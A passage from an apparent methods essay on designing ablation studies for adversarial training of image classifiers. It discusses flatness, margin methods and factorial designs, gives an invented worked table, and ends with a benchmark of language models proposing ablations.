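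*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* tests a proposed cause of robust overfitting, that the network memorises noise in training images it cannot learn robustly. If so, the labels of those images should hardly matter. The researchers gave them random labels and trained a ResNet-18 by plain adversarial training. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these images during training, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as before. As a control, they randomised the labels of an equal number of learnable images, which severely reduced test performance. Without this control, the result might only show that a few wrong labels do no harm.

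### Flat minima

Many regularisers may share a mechanism. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a wide range of regularisers and measured how flat the loss was around the final weights. They moved each layer's weights in a random direction by up to half the layer's norm, attacked the images again, and recorded how much the loss on the attacked images rose. They averaged the rise over ten random moves, so a lower number means a flatter loss.

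Across all their models, this number had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images when they measured it with small random changes to the weights. The correlation was 0.54 when they used the most damaging small change instead.

The table below covers nine of the regularisers. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that looks for flat regions, AutoAugment is a form of data augmentation, label noise randomly changes some training labels, and SiLU is a smooth activation function. The last two columns show the gain in accuracy under AutoAttack over plain adversarial training, calculated from the published error rates. This baseline has a flatness of 1.21 and an accuracy of 37.2% at the last epoch, or 45.4% with early stopping.

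| Component | Flatness | Gain at last epoch | Gain with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 6.6 | −0.9 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.50 | 4.7 | −0.2 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 4.2 | −2.3 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| SiLU | 1.71 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

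Seven of the nine components make the loss flatter, although they act on different parts of training: the data, the labels, the weights and the loss function. The five components with the largest gains at the last epoch lose at least four fifths of that gain when training with and without the component is stopped early. Most of what these five add at the last epoch is therefore accuracy that plain training had reached and then lost to overfitting.

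Weight averaging doesn't fit this pattern. It leaves the loss no flatter than plain training by this measure, and it keeps more than half its gain with early stopping, which agrees with the results from *MEAT*. The scores come from only 1,000 test images, though, so differences of a point or two in the last column could be due to chance.

Flatness correlates with robustness but may not cause it. Stutz and colleagues found that the loss gets sharper as a network overfits and that early stopping selects a flatter checkpoint. Any component that reduces overfitting would therefore also flatten the loss, whatever its mechanism. Entropy-SGD gives the flattest loss in the table, yet five other components improve robustness more at the last epoch.

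Flatness is also more closely related to the loss than to accuracy. Label smoothing nearly halves the flatness number but raises accuracy by only 1.6 points. Stutz and colleagues explain that guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, and that overfitted networks usually have a higher loss on attacked images. Lowering the loss towards 2.3 mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting them.

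An intermediate quantity can even change when the network's behaviour doesn't. One example is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), another common measure of sharpness. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network's weights in a way that did not affect its robustness, this eigenvalue went from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the direction of the rescaling. Their own measure avoids the problem because it scales each random move to the size of the weights.

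More recent work has weakened the case for flatness as a general explanation. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves for a very small network that a solution can be arbitrarily flat and still badly overfit noisy labels, because the loss levels off as the outputs grow towards infinity. However, gradient descent did not reach such solutions in the paper's experiments. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) proves that flatness implies robustness only close to the data. It also reports that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

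### Taking two margin methods apart

An image's margin is its distance from the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. An attacker who cannot move the image that far cannot change the answer, so some methods train the network to have larger margins. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) examined a simple method of this kind and a more complex successor, DyART, to find out which of DyART's additions matter.

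The simple method estimates the margin with the same fraction as the linear approximation for label smoothing, the logit gap over the size of the gradient difference. DyART makes five changes:

- It begins with a burn-in period of ordinary training.
- An exponential loss penalises small margins most heavily.
- The attack FAB searches for the boundary, in place of the linear estimate.
- A "soft" boundary, which treats all the wrong classes together, makes the search cheaper.
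- A formula gives the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, which the simple method only approximates.

Brooks and colleagues added the first four to the simple method, alone or in pairs, using a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. They left out the weight averaging and the 10 million generated images also used in DyART. Each row after the first shows the version with the best accuracy under Auto-PGD.

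| Version | No attack | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple method | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential loss | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With boundary search | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With boundary search and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The simple method with burn-in and exponential loss beats DyART by 15.74 points under Auto-PGD but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues still conclude from the Auto-PGD scores that burn-in and the exponential loss are beneficial. The AutoAttack scores don't support adding either one to the simple method.

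The simple method's approximation may explain the false gains. It treats the denominator of the estimated margin as a constant when it updates the weights, so training can enlarge the estimate only by widening the gap between the logits. A wider gap makes the network more confident without necessarily moving the decision boundary, and the added confidence can mask the gradient that Auto-PGD follows.

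Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's advantage comes from its more accurate margin gradients. This is plausible, but the table has no row that adds only those gradients to the simple method. The closest row, with boundary search and soft boundary, also lacks burn-in and the exponential loss. Measuring the margins would have tested the explanation more directly. A strong attack can measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example in every row, and that distance should grow if burn-in enlarges the margins.

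### Network size and training method

The difference between a component's effects in two settings is an interaction between the component and the setting. Its standard error is again about 0.46 points for single runs of standard adversarial training.

Pang and colleagues tested the smooth activation function Softplus on networks of different sizes. The table shows the change in score when Softplus replaces ReLU, calculated from their reported scores.

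| Loss and limit | Network | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | +0.72 | – |
| Plain, 8/255 | WRN-34-10 | −0.16 | +0.51 |
| Plain, 8/255 | WRN-34-20 | +0.27 | +0.38 |
| TRADES, 0.031 | WRN-34-10 | −0.49 | −0.44 |
| TRADES, 0.031 | WRN-34-20 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | WRN-34-10 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | WRN-34-20 | −0.41 | −0.18 |

Pang and colleagues infer that smooth activation functions help small networks more. On the six wide networks, the average change under PGD-10 is −0.11 points, which is 0.83 below the gain on ResNet-18. Assuming typical variation between seeds, that difference is a little over two standard errors. The inference is reasonable, but the differences in sign among the wide networks come from changes too small to interpret.

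Other effects in the same paper are more stable. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack with all four training methods tested, though the gain varied. It was around 3 points for plain adversarial training and TRADES, but only 1.07 and 1.42 points for two faster methods.

On six network designs, they also switched batch normalisation from "train" to "eval" mode while generating the training attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images rose every time, by 0.89 to 1.91 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose on three designs and fell on three, by at most 0.34 points. A test on ResNet-18 alone would have shown a small gain on both measures, but only the gain on unaltered images appeared on all six designs.

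### Extra data

Gowal and colleagues' table shows the gain in robust accuracy from each of several components on WideResNet-28-10, with and without 500,000 extra images from the web. One component is MART, a loss that treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones.

| Component | Without extra images | With extra images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 1.41 | 0.73 | −0.68 |
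| TRADES | 1.11 | 1.04 | −0.07 |
| MART | 1.13 | −0.16 | −1.29 |
| SiLU | 0.80 | 1.13 | +0.33 |

TRADES and MART give similar gains without the extra images, but adding the images eliminates MART's gain while TRADES keeps its own. If the plain baselines are the ten-run averages, each change in gain has a standard error of about 0.36 points, so MART's loss is hard to attribute to chance. The gain from weight averaging halves, which is a borderline change of about two standard errors. The ranking of the other activation functions also changes when the extra images are added.

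Later work found a similar problem with data augmentation. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images. None of the stronger augmentations it tried, including CutMix and one designed for adversarial training, gave higher robust accuracy than ordinary cropping and flipping. The paper says this contradicts earlier research and suggests that the benefit of stronger augmentation may depend on the implementation. The results conflict less than this implies, because Rebuffi and colleagues had also found no gain from CutMix on this network once they added generated images.

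### Architecture and type of threat

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) has the broadest comparison of architectures. It tests 11 training techniques on the ImageNet photograph dataset by switching them on and off while keeping all other settings the same. Besides convolutional networks such as ResNet, it covers a vision transformer (ViT) and an MLP-Mixer, which both divide the image into patches. Most of these networks had ordinary training, so the results are weak evidence about components added to adversarial training.

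Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly reduced robustness to attacks in most cases. But it raised the transformer's score on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs from 29.9 to 40.5, so its effect on that network's robustness depends on the threat. The optimiser AdamW reduced robustness on ResNet but raised accuracy under PGD attack from 11.4% to 21.6% on MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network. Weight averaging helped convolutional networks against attacks and made little difference to the other two designs. Tang and colleagues conclude that no technique improves robustness for every architecture and every kind of noise.

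Some of these effects may come from the fixed settings. With a training recipe designed for transformers, the same network scored 41.5 on corrupted photographs, higher than its score with dropout under the common recipe. Dropout may therefore have been compensating for a recipe that did not suit the network.

Label smoothing raised the Mixer's accuracy from 0.2% to 8.3% under a PGD attack with a limit of 2/255. In an ordinarily trained network, a gain like this could easily come from gradient masking. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found much smaller effects in adversarially trained networks. Doubling the smoothing strength from 0.1 to 0.2 raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points on a transformer and lowered it by 0.2 points on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Differences this small show only that the setting hardly matters.

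### Justifying the method as published

Authors can fairly argue that a removal table only has to justify the method they published. If they claim only that each component improves this network on this dataset under this attack, they don't need to explain why or show results on other networks. Such a table is also enough for a reader who plans to use the whole method unchanged.

A complete recipe can also work in new settings even when nobody knows which components still contribute. Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a larger network, then used the same settings on CIFAR-100. Without extra data, the model reached 30.03% robust accuracy, compared with 18.95% for the best earlier model. Part of that gain must come from the network, because it was far larger than the earlier ResNet-18. One of the components might have done nothing on CIFAR-100, but including it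 would only have wasted some computation.

The reply is not enough when a paper gives a reason for the combination, as Carlini and colleagues ask authors to do, or recommends a component for use in other methods. Researchers often add one component of a published method to their own, which has different data and other components. Someone who chose MART for its 1.13-point gain and then trained with 500,000 extra images would have gained nothing from it.

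## Designing an ablation that can show components work together

A removal table changes one component at a time, which was once standard advice for experiments of any kind. Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, wrote in 1926 that "only one question should be asked at a time". The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Russell had hired, replied in the same journal that nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", meaning several questions asked together. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) notes that Fisher could not yet point to a single successful experiment designed on the new principles. By 1935 many national agricultural research organisations were using them. Fisher's view has since prevailed in most of applied science, but most ablation tables still change one component at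 a time.

### Testing every combination

In a factorial design, the experimenter tests every combination of the factors under study. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, explains the method with an experiment on peas, which received nitrogen, potash, both or neither. These are the total yields in pounds from the six plots given each treatment.

| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| No potash | 317.3 | 365.1 |
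| Potash | 307.5 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen raises the yield by 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it, an average of 33.7. Potash lowers the yield by 9.8 pounds without nitrogen and 38.0 with it, an average of 23.9. The interaction is 19.6 − 47.8, or −28.2 pounds.

A removal table for the same experiment would start from the plots with both fertilisers. Removing nitrogen lowers the yield by 19.6 pounds, and removing potash raises it by 38.0. Yates concluded that an experimenter with these results would rightly give up potash but would also dismiss nitrogen as trivial, "a seriously erroneous judgment" if the interaction is real. Without potash, nitrogen adds 47.8 pounds. The interaction is only about 1.5 standard errors, though, so Yates recommended using the average effects until other experiments showed a consistent pattern.

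AI researchers have looked for interactions in this way before. *Dominic* (Howe, Cohen and colleagues, 1986) describes a program that designs mechanical devices by repeatedly modifying a first attempt. Howe ran 125 experiments on different configurations of the program, selectively removing components, because there was no other way to find out how their interactions affected its designs. Each experiment only required running a finished program, whereas adversarial training has to start again for every combination of components. This is the main practical objection to factorial designs in robustness research.

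### Two ways to spend forty runs

A factorial design needs more rows than a removal table, but not necessarily more training runs. For a method with three components, 40 runs would cover either the four rows of a removal table with ten seeds each or all eight combinations with five seeds each.

The factorial design measures the average effect of each component, which statisticians call its main effect. For component A, it is the mean of the four changes that A makes:

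$$\bar{\Delta}_A = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing) + v(AB)-v(B) + v(AC)-v(C) + v(ABC)-v(BC)\big]$$

Twenty of the 40 runs include A and twenty do not, so all 40 contribute to the estimate of A's average effect. Grouping the same runs by whether they include B gives B's average effect, and likewise for C. Yates describes each plot in a two-factor experiment as "used twice over", and here each run is used three times. In a removal table, only the full method's ten runs are used more than once.

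The table gives the standard errors as multiples of the seed deviation $s$.

| Quantity | 4 rows, 10 seeds | 8 rows, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a component | – | 0.32$s$ |
| Drop from the full method | 0.45$s$ | 0.63$s$ |
| Interaction of two components, averaged over the third | – | 0.63$s$ |
| Interaction of two components, with the third present | – | 0.89$s$ |

With $s = 0.23$ points, the factorial design has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.2 points or an averaged interaction of about 0.4 points. A removal table would need 80 runs to measure its drops as precisely as the factorial design measures average effects with 40 runs.

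But the average effect is not the effect within the full method. In the earlier invented example with all eight combinations, A and B largely overlapped. A's average effect is 1.88 points there, but removing A from the full method costs only 0.5. C's average effect is smaller than A's, at 1.38 points, although removing C costs three times as much as removing A. The two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{LOO}_A = \bar{\Delta}_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(I_{AB}+I_{AC}\big) + \tfrac{1}{4} I_{ABC}$$

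where $I_{AB}$ and $I_{AC}$ are interactions averaged over the third component, and $I_{ABC}$ is the amount by which C changes the interaction of A and B. If all three are zero, the average effect equals the drop and measures it more precisely than a removal table does. If they are not, the drop has to come from only two of the eight rows, and its standard error is 0.63$s$ instead of 0.45$s$. For authors who claim only that each component improves the full method, the removal table is therefore the better use of 40 runs.

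Textbook advice on average effects is mixed. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, argues that a conclusion has "a wider inductive basis" when the other factors were varied than when they were fixed. This favours average effects for readers who want to add a component to a different method. Krishnamachari warns against averaging over conditions that matter separately, because the average can hide where a method helps. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, calls marginality essential to interpreting such data. In practice, this means looking at the interactions first, since an average effect can be misleading when they are large.

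Authors can also divide the seeds unequally. Giving seven seeds to the full method and to each of its three removals, and three to each of the other four combinations, still takes 40 runs. The standard error of a drop falls from 0.63$s$ to 0.53$s$. The standard error of an average effect rises only from 0.32$s$ to 0.35$s$, and that of an averaged interaction from 0.63$s$ to 0.69$s$. Authors can instead start with equal seeds and later add more to the rows that turn out to matter. Yates points out that this loses nothing, because the later results can be combined with the earlier ones.

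### Four components in eight combinations

Four components have 16 combinations, and a half-fraction tests a carefully chosen eight of them. The usual choice is every combination with an even number of components:

$$\varnothing,\; AB,\; AC,\; AD,\; BC,\; BD,\; CD,\; ABCD$$

Each component is present in four of these rows and absent in four. Each of the other components is present in half of the rows with A and half of the rows without A. Forty runs, five per row, therefore measure all four average effects, each with a standard error of 0.32$s$, provided that interactions among three components are negligible.

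The half-fraction cannot separate the interaction of two components from that of the other two. To estimate the interaction of A and B, one adds the scores of the four rows that contain both or neither ($\varnothing$, AB, CD and ABCD), subtracts the other four scores and halves the result. The same four rows contain both or neither of C and D, so the calculation for C and D is identical, and it gives the sum of the two interactions. If A and B reinforce each other by 2 points while C and D overlap by 2, the half-fraction gives zero for both pairs. The interactions of AC and BD are also inseparable, as are those of AD and BC.

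Statisticians classify fractional designs by which effects they cannot separate. JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* describes designs like this one as resolution IV, meaning that single-component effects can be separated from pairwise interactions, but pairwise interactions may not be separable from each other. A half-fraction of three components, such as the full method and the three single components, is only resolution III, so it cannot separate the average effect of A from the interaction of B and C. With five components, the standard half-fraction uses 16 of the 32 combinations and can separate all pairwise interactions from each other, according to the course notes *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs*.

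For an ablation, the even half also has the drawback of including the full method and the baseline but none of the four removals, while the odd half includes all the removals but not the full method. Neither half gives any leave-one-out effect directly, so a half-fraction is better suited to an early search through many components than to a paper's final table.

Twelve of the sixteen possible on/off combinations of four components are enough to estimate each component's average effect and all six pairwise interactions separately, if interactions among three or more components are negligible. Stat-Ease, a company that makes software for designing experiments, describes this three-quarter design.

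### Adding rows to a removal table

Authors who already have a removal table can often extend it. With three components, adding the baseline and the three single-component rows completes the factorial design. With four, adding the baseline and the four single-component rows brings the table to ten rows, leaving out only the six pairs. Each component then has both a leave-one-out and an add-one-in effect, and the difference between them shows how much the component's effect depends on the other three together, but not which of the three is responsible. Adding two pairs that share a component, such as AB and AC, brings the total to twelve rows, enough to work out all six pair interactions under the same assumption about larger groups.

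If the paper makes a claim about only one pair, a single extra row is enough. It removes both components at once, and the interaction inside the full method is

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{A\}) - v(N\setminus\{B\}) + v(N\setminus\{A,B\})$$

For three components, the table then has five rows, and 40 runs allow eight seeds per row. The standard error is 0.5$s$ for a drop, only slightly larger than in the plain removal table, and 0.71$s$ for the interaction. The interaction estimate applies only when the third component is present. The recommended version of the method includes that component, so this restriction rarely matters to the paper's claim. For most papers that combine three or four regularisers, the double removal gives the most information for the least computation.

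### A procedure

The order of the steps matters because results can influence later choices. Krishnamachari cites the "garden of forking paths" argument that choosing a measure or cutoff after seeing the data has the same effect as running many more tests than the paper reports.

1. State which sense of "complementary" the paper claims. If it is that every component helps the full method, the removal rows are enough. A claim that gains add up or reinforce each other needs the combinations behind each interaction, as well as a choice between percentage points and ratios. A claim about different mechanisms also needs a measurement other than the final score.

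2. List the combinations to train, and name one comparison as the primary test.

3. Fix the attack and the tuning budget. Every row gets the same number of tuning trials on held-out images, and an adapted attack if any component changes how the model processes its inputs.

4. Choose the smallest effect $\Delta$ that would matter, and work out the number of seeds. Krishnamachari gives a rule for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, $n \approx 8(s_d/\Delta)^2$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the comparison when each row has one run. For a drop, $s_d$ is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and for an interaction it is $2s$. With $s = 0.23$, detecting half a point takes four seeds per row for a drop and seven for an interaction. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 points takes 19 seeds in each of four rows, or 76 runs. A short pilot can supply $s$, although the rule is slightly optimistic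 when there are only a few seeds.

5. Decide what counts as a failed run. A crashed machine is a reason to repeat the run, but a low score is not. Krishnamachari advises reporting how many runs were excluded and treating crashes as results where they reflect the method. If training collapses in one run out of ten without a certain component, preventing the collapse may be that component's main benefit.

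6. Give each source of randomness its own stream of random numbers, so that runs with the same seed start from the same weights and see the images in the same order in every row. A single shared stream won't do this. CutMix draws random numbers of its own, so removing it would change every later draw. Matching the rows reduces noise only if paired runs tend to score high or low together, which the pilot can check.

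7. Spread the rows over the available machines in random order. The barley field that Rothamsted laid out in 1852 tested fertilisers in nearly every combination, but each source of nitrogen had its own strip of land. Yates notes that a gradual change in the soil across those strips would have looked like an effect of nitrogen. Training all the rows with distillation on a newer software version would create the same problem.

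8. Report every planned row, with a 95% interval for each drop and interaction, including those near zero.

The last step needs particular care when a paper claims that two gains simply add up. An interaction that is not statistically significant may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Krishnamachari recommends an equivalence test instead. Researchers set a margin before training, such as half a point in either direction, and claim that the gains add up only if the whole 95% interval for the interaction lies inside it.

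### A specimen table

The following invented results show what a completed factorial ablation could look like for weight averaging, self-distillation and CutMix added to plain adversarial training. Each row has five seeds, and no run failed. The primary test is the interaction between averaging and CutMix, and the margin for calling gains additive is 0.5 points.

| Components | No attack | AutoAttack | Seed deviation |
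|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 48.1 | 0.19 |
| Averaging | 82.9 | 49.6 | 0.25 |
| Distillation | 82.1 | 49.9 | 0.21 |
| CutMix | 83.0 | 47.7 | 0.28 |
| Averaging + distillation | 82.6 | 50.2 | 0.18 |
| Averaging + CutMix | 84.1 | 51.2 | 0.22 |
| Distillation + CutMix | 82.8 | 49.7 | 0.24 |
| All three | 83.9 | 51.9 | 0.17 |

The seed deviations combine to 0.22 points. The authors then calculate the effects from the AutoAttack scores, with 95% intervals.

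| Component | Alone | In the full method | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.5 ± 0.28 | 2.2 ± 0.28 | 1.88 ± 0.14 |
| Distillation | 1.8 ± 0.28 | 0.7 ± 0.28 | 1.28 ± 0.14 |
| CutMix | −0.4 ± 0.28 | 1.7 ± 0.28 | 0.68 ± 0.14 |

| Pair | Interaction, averaged over the third component |
|---|---|
| Averaging and CutMix | 1.95 ± 0.28 |
| Averaging and distillation | −1.25 ± 0.28 |
| Distillation and CutMix | 0.15 ± 0.28 |

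A removal table would contain only the last row of scores and the three rows above it. All three drops are clearly positive, so every component helps when the other two are present. The other four rows show that the three pairs behave differently. Averaging and CutMix reinforce each other, and CutMix is harmful without one of its partners. Averaging and distillation overlap, so someone who already uses averaging should expect distillation to add less than the 1.8 points it gains on its own. For distillation and CutMix, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.43, inside the margin, so their gains roughly add up.

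Together, the three components gain 3.8 points over the baseline, more than the 2.9-point sum of their separate gains. Reporting only that comparison would be accurate but would hide the overlap between averaging and distillation. The three-way interaction, −0.1 ± 0.57, is too uncertain to interpret.

### Current guidance and tools

Krishnamachari provides the fullest recent guide for computing papers. Its section on operating conditions, such as server load, warns that changing one factor at a time cannot detect interactions. A separate section on ablation lists three designs: removing components, adding them, and swapping each for a simpler alternative. It recommends swaps where a natural alternative exists, and the same seeds and conditions as the main results. It doesn't suggest testing combinations of components, though it warns that a clean ablation cannot show that components are independent.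 The guide includes a planning worksheet and an add-on for the coding assistant Claude Code that checks a draft paper against its advice.

Guidance written specifically for robust vision models is less demanding. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding what to ablate. It covers properties of the model, such as its activation function and training loss, properties of the data, such as the number of classes, and other influences such as sensor noise. The list of candidates is useful, but the worked example is a plain removal table that starts with a network trained on PGD attacks with weight decay and random cropping, then removes each of the three in turn. Gupta and Passerone say that comparing the results quantifies each technique's contribution to robustness. Weight decay and cropping may well overlap, since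 both can limit overfitting, but checking this would require a fifth row with PGD attacks alone.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can plan ablations. In the first of its two tasks, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablations. A panel of three language models then compares these with those reported in the paper. This task covers 83 papers from 14 conferences, with 230 ablations in total. In the second task, a model reads one of 350 complete submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and proposes two missing ablations, which the panel compares with the reviewers' requests. On plans that people had also labelled, the panel's judgments agreed moderately well with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement).

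The best model tested, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average over the two tasks, and 33% of its proposals matched a target. In an earlier version of the paper, the best system found 29%. Running the model as an agent with tools for inspecting files did not improve its results. Ten doctoral students each tried the first task on one paper. They scored 0.66 on F1, which combines the share of targets found and the share of proposals that match a target on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

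The models were better at proposing removals than modifications, which make up 59% of the ablations in the first task. When they suggested a modification, they often varied a numerical setting instead of finding a meaningful substitute for the component.

Abramovich and Chechik ask models to propose removing or modifying a component, and score the proposals against the ablations that authors ran or reviewers requested. A model that proposed removing two components together would earn credit only if an author or reviewer had thought of it too, so a high score would not necessarily mean that the model can plan an ablation that shows components work together. When they checked the best model's unmatched proposals, they found that 7 of 105 were useful ablations missing from the original papers.
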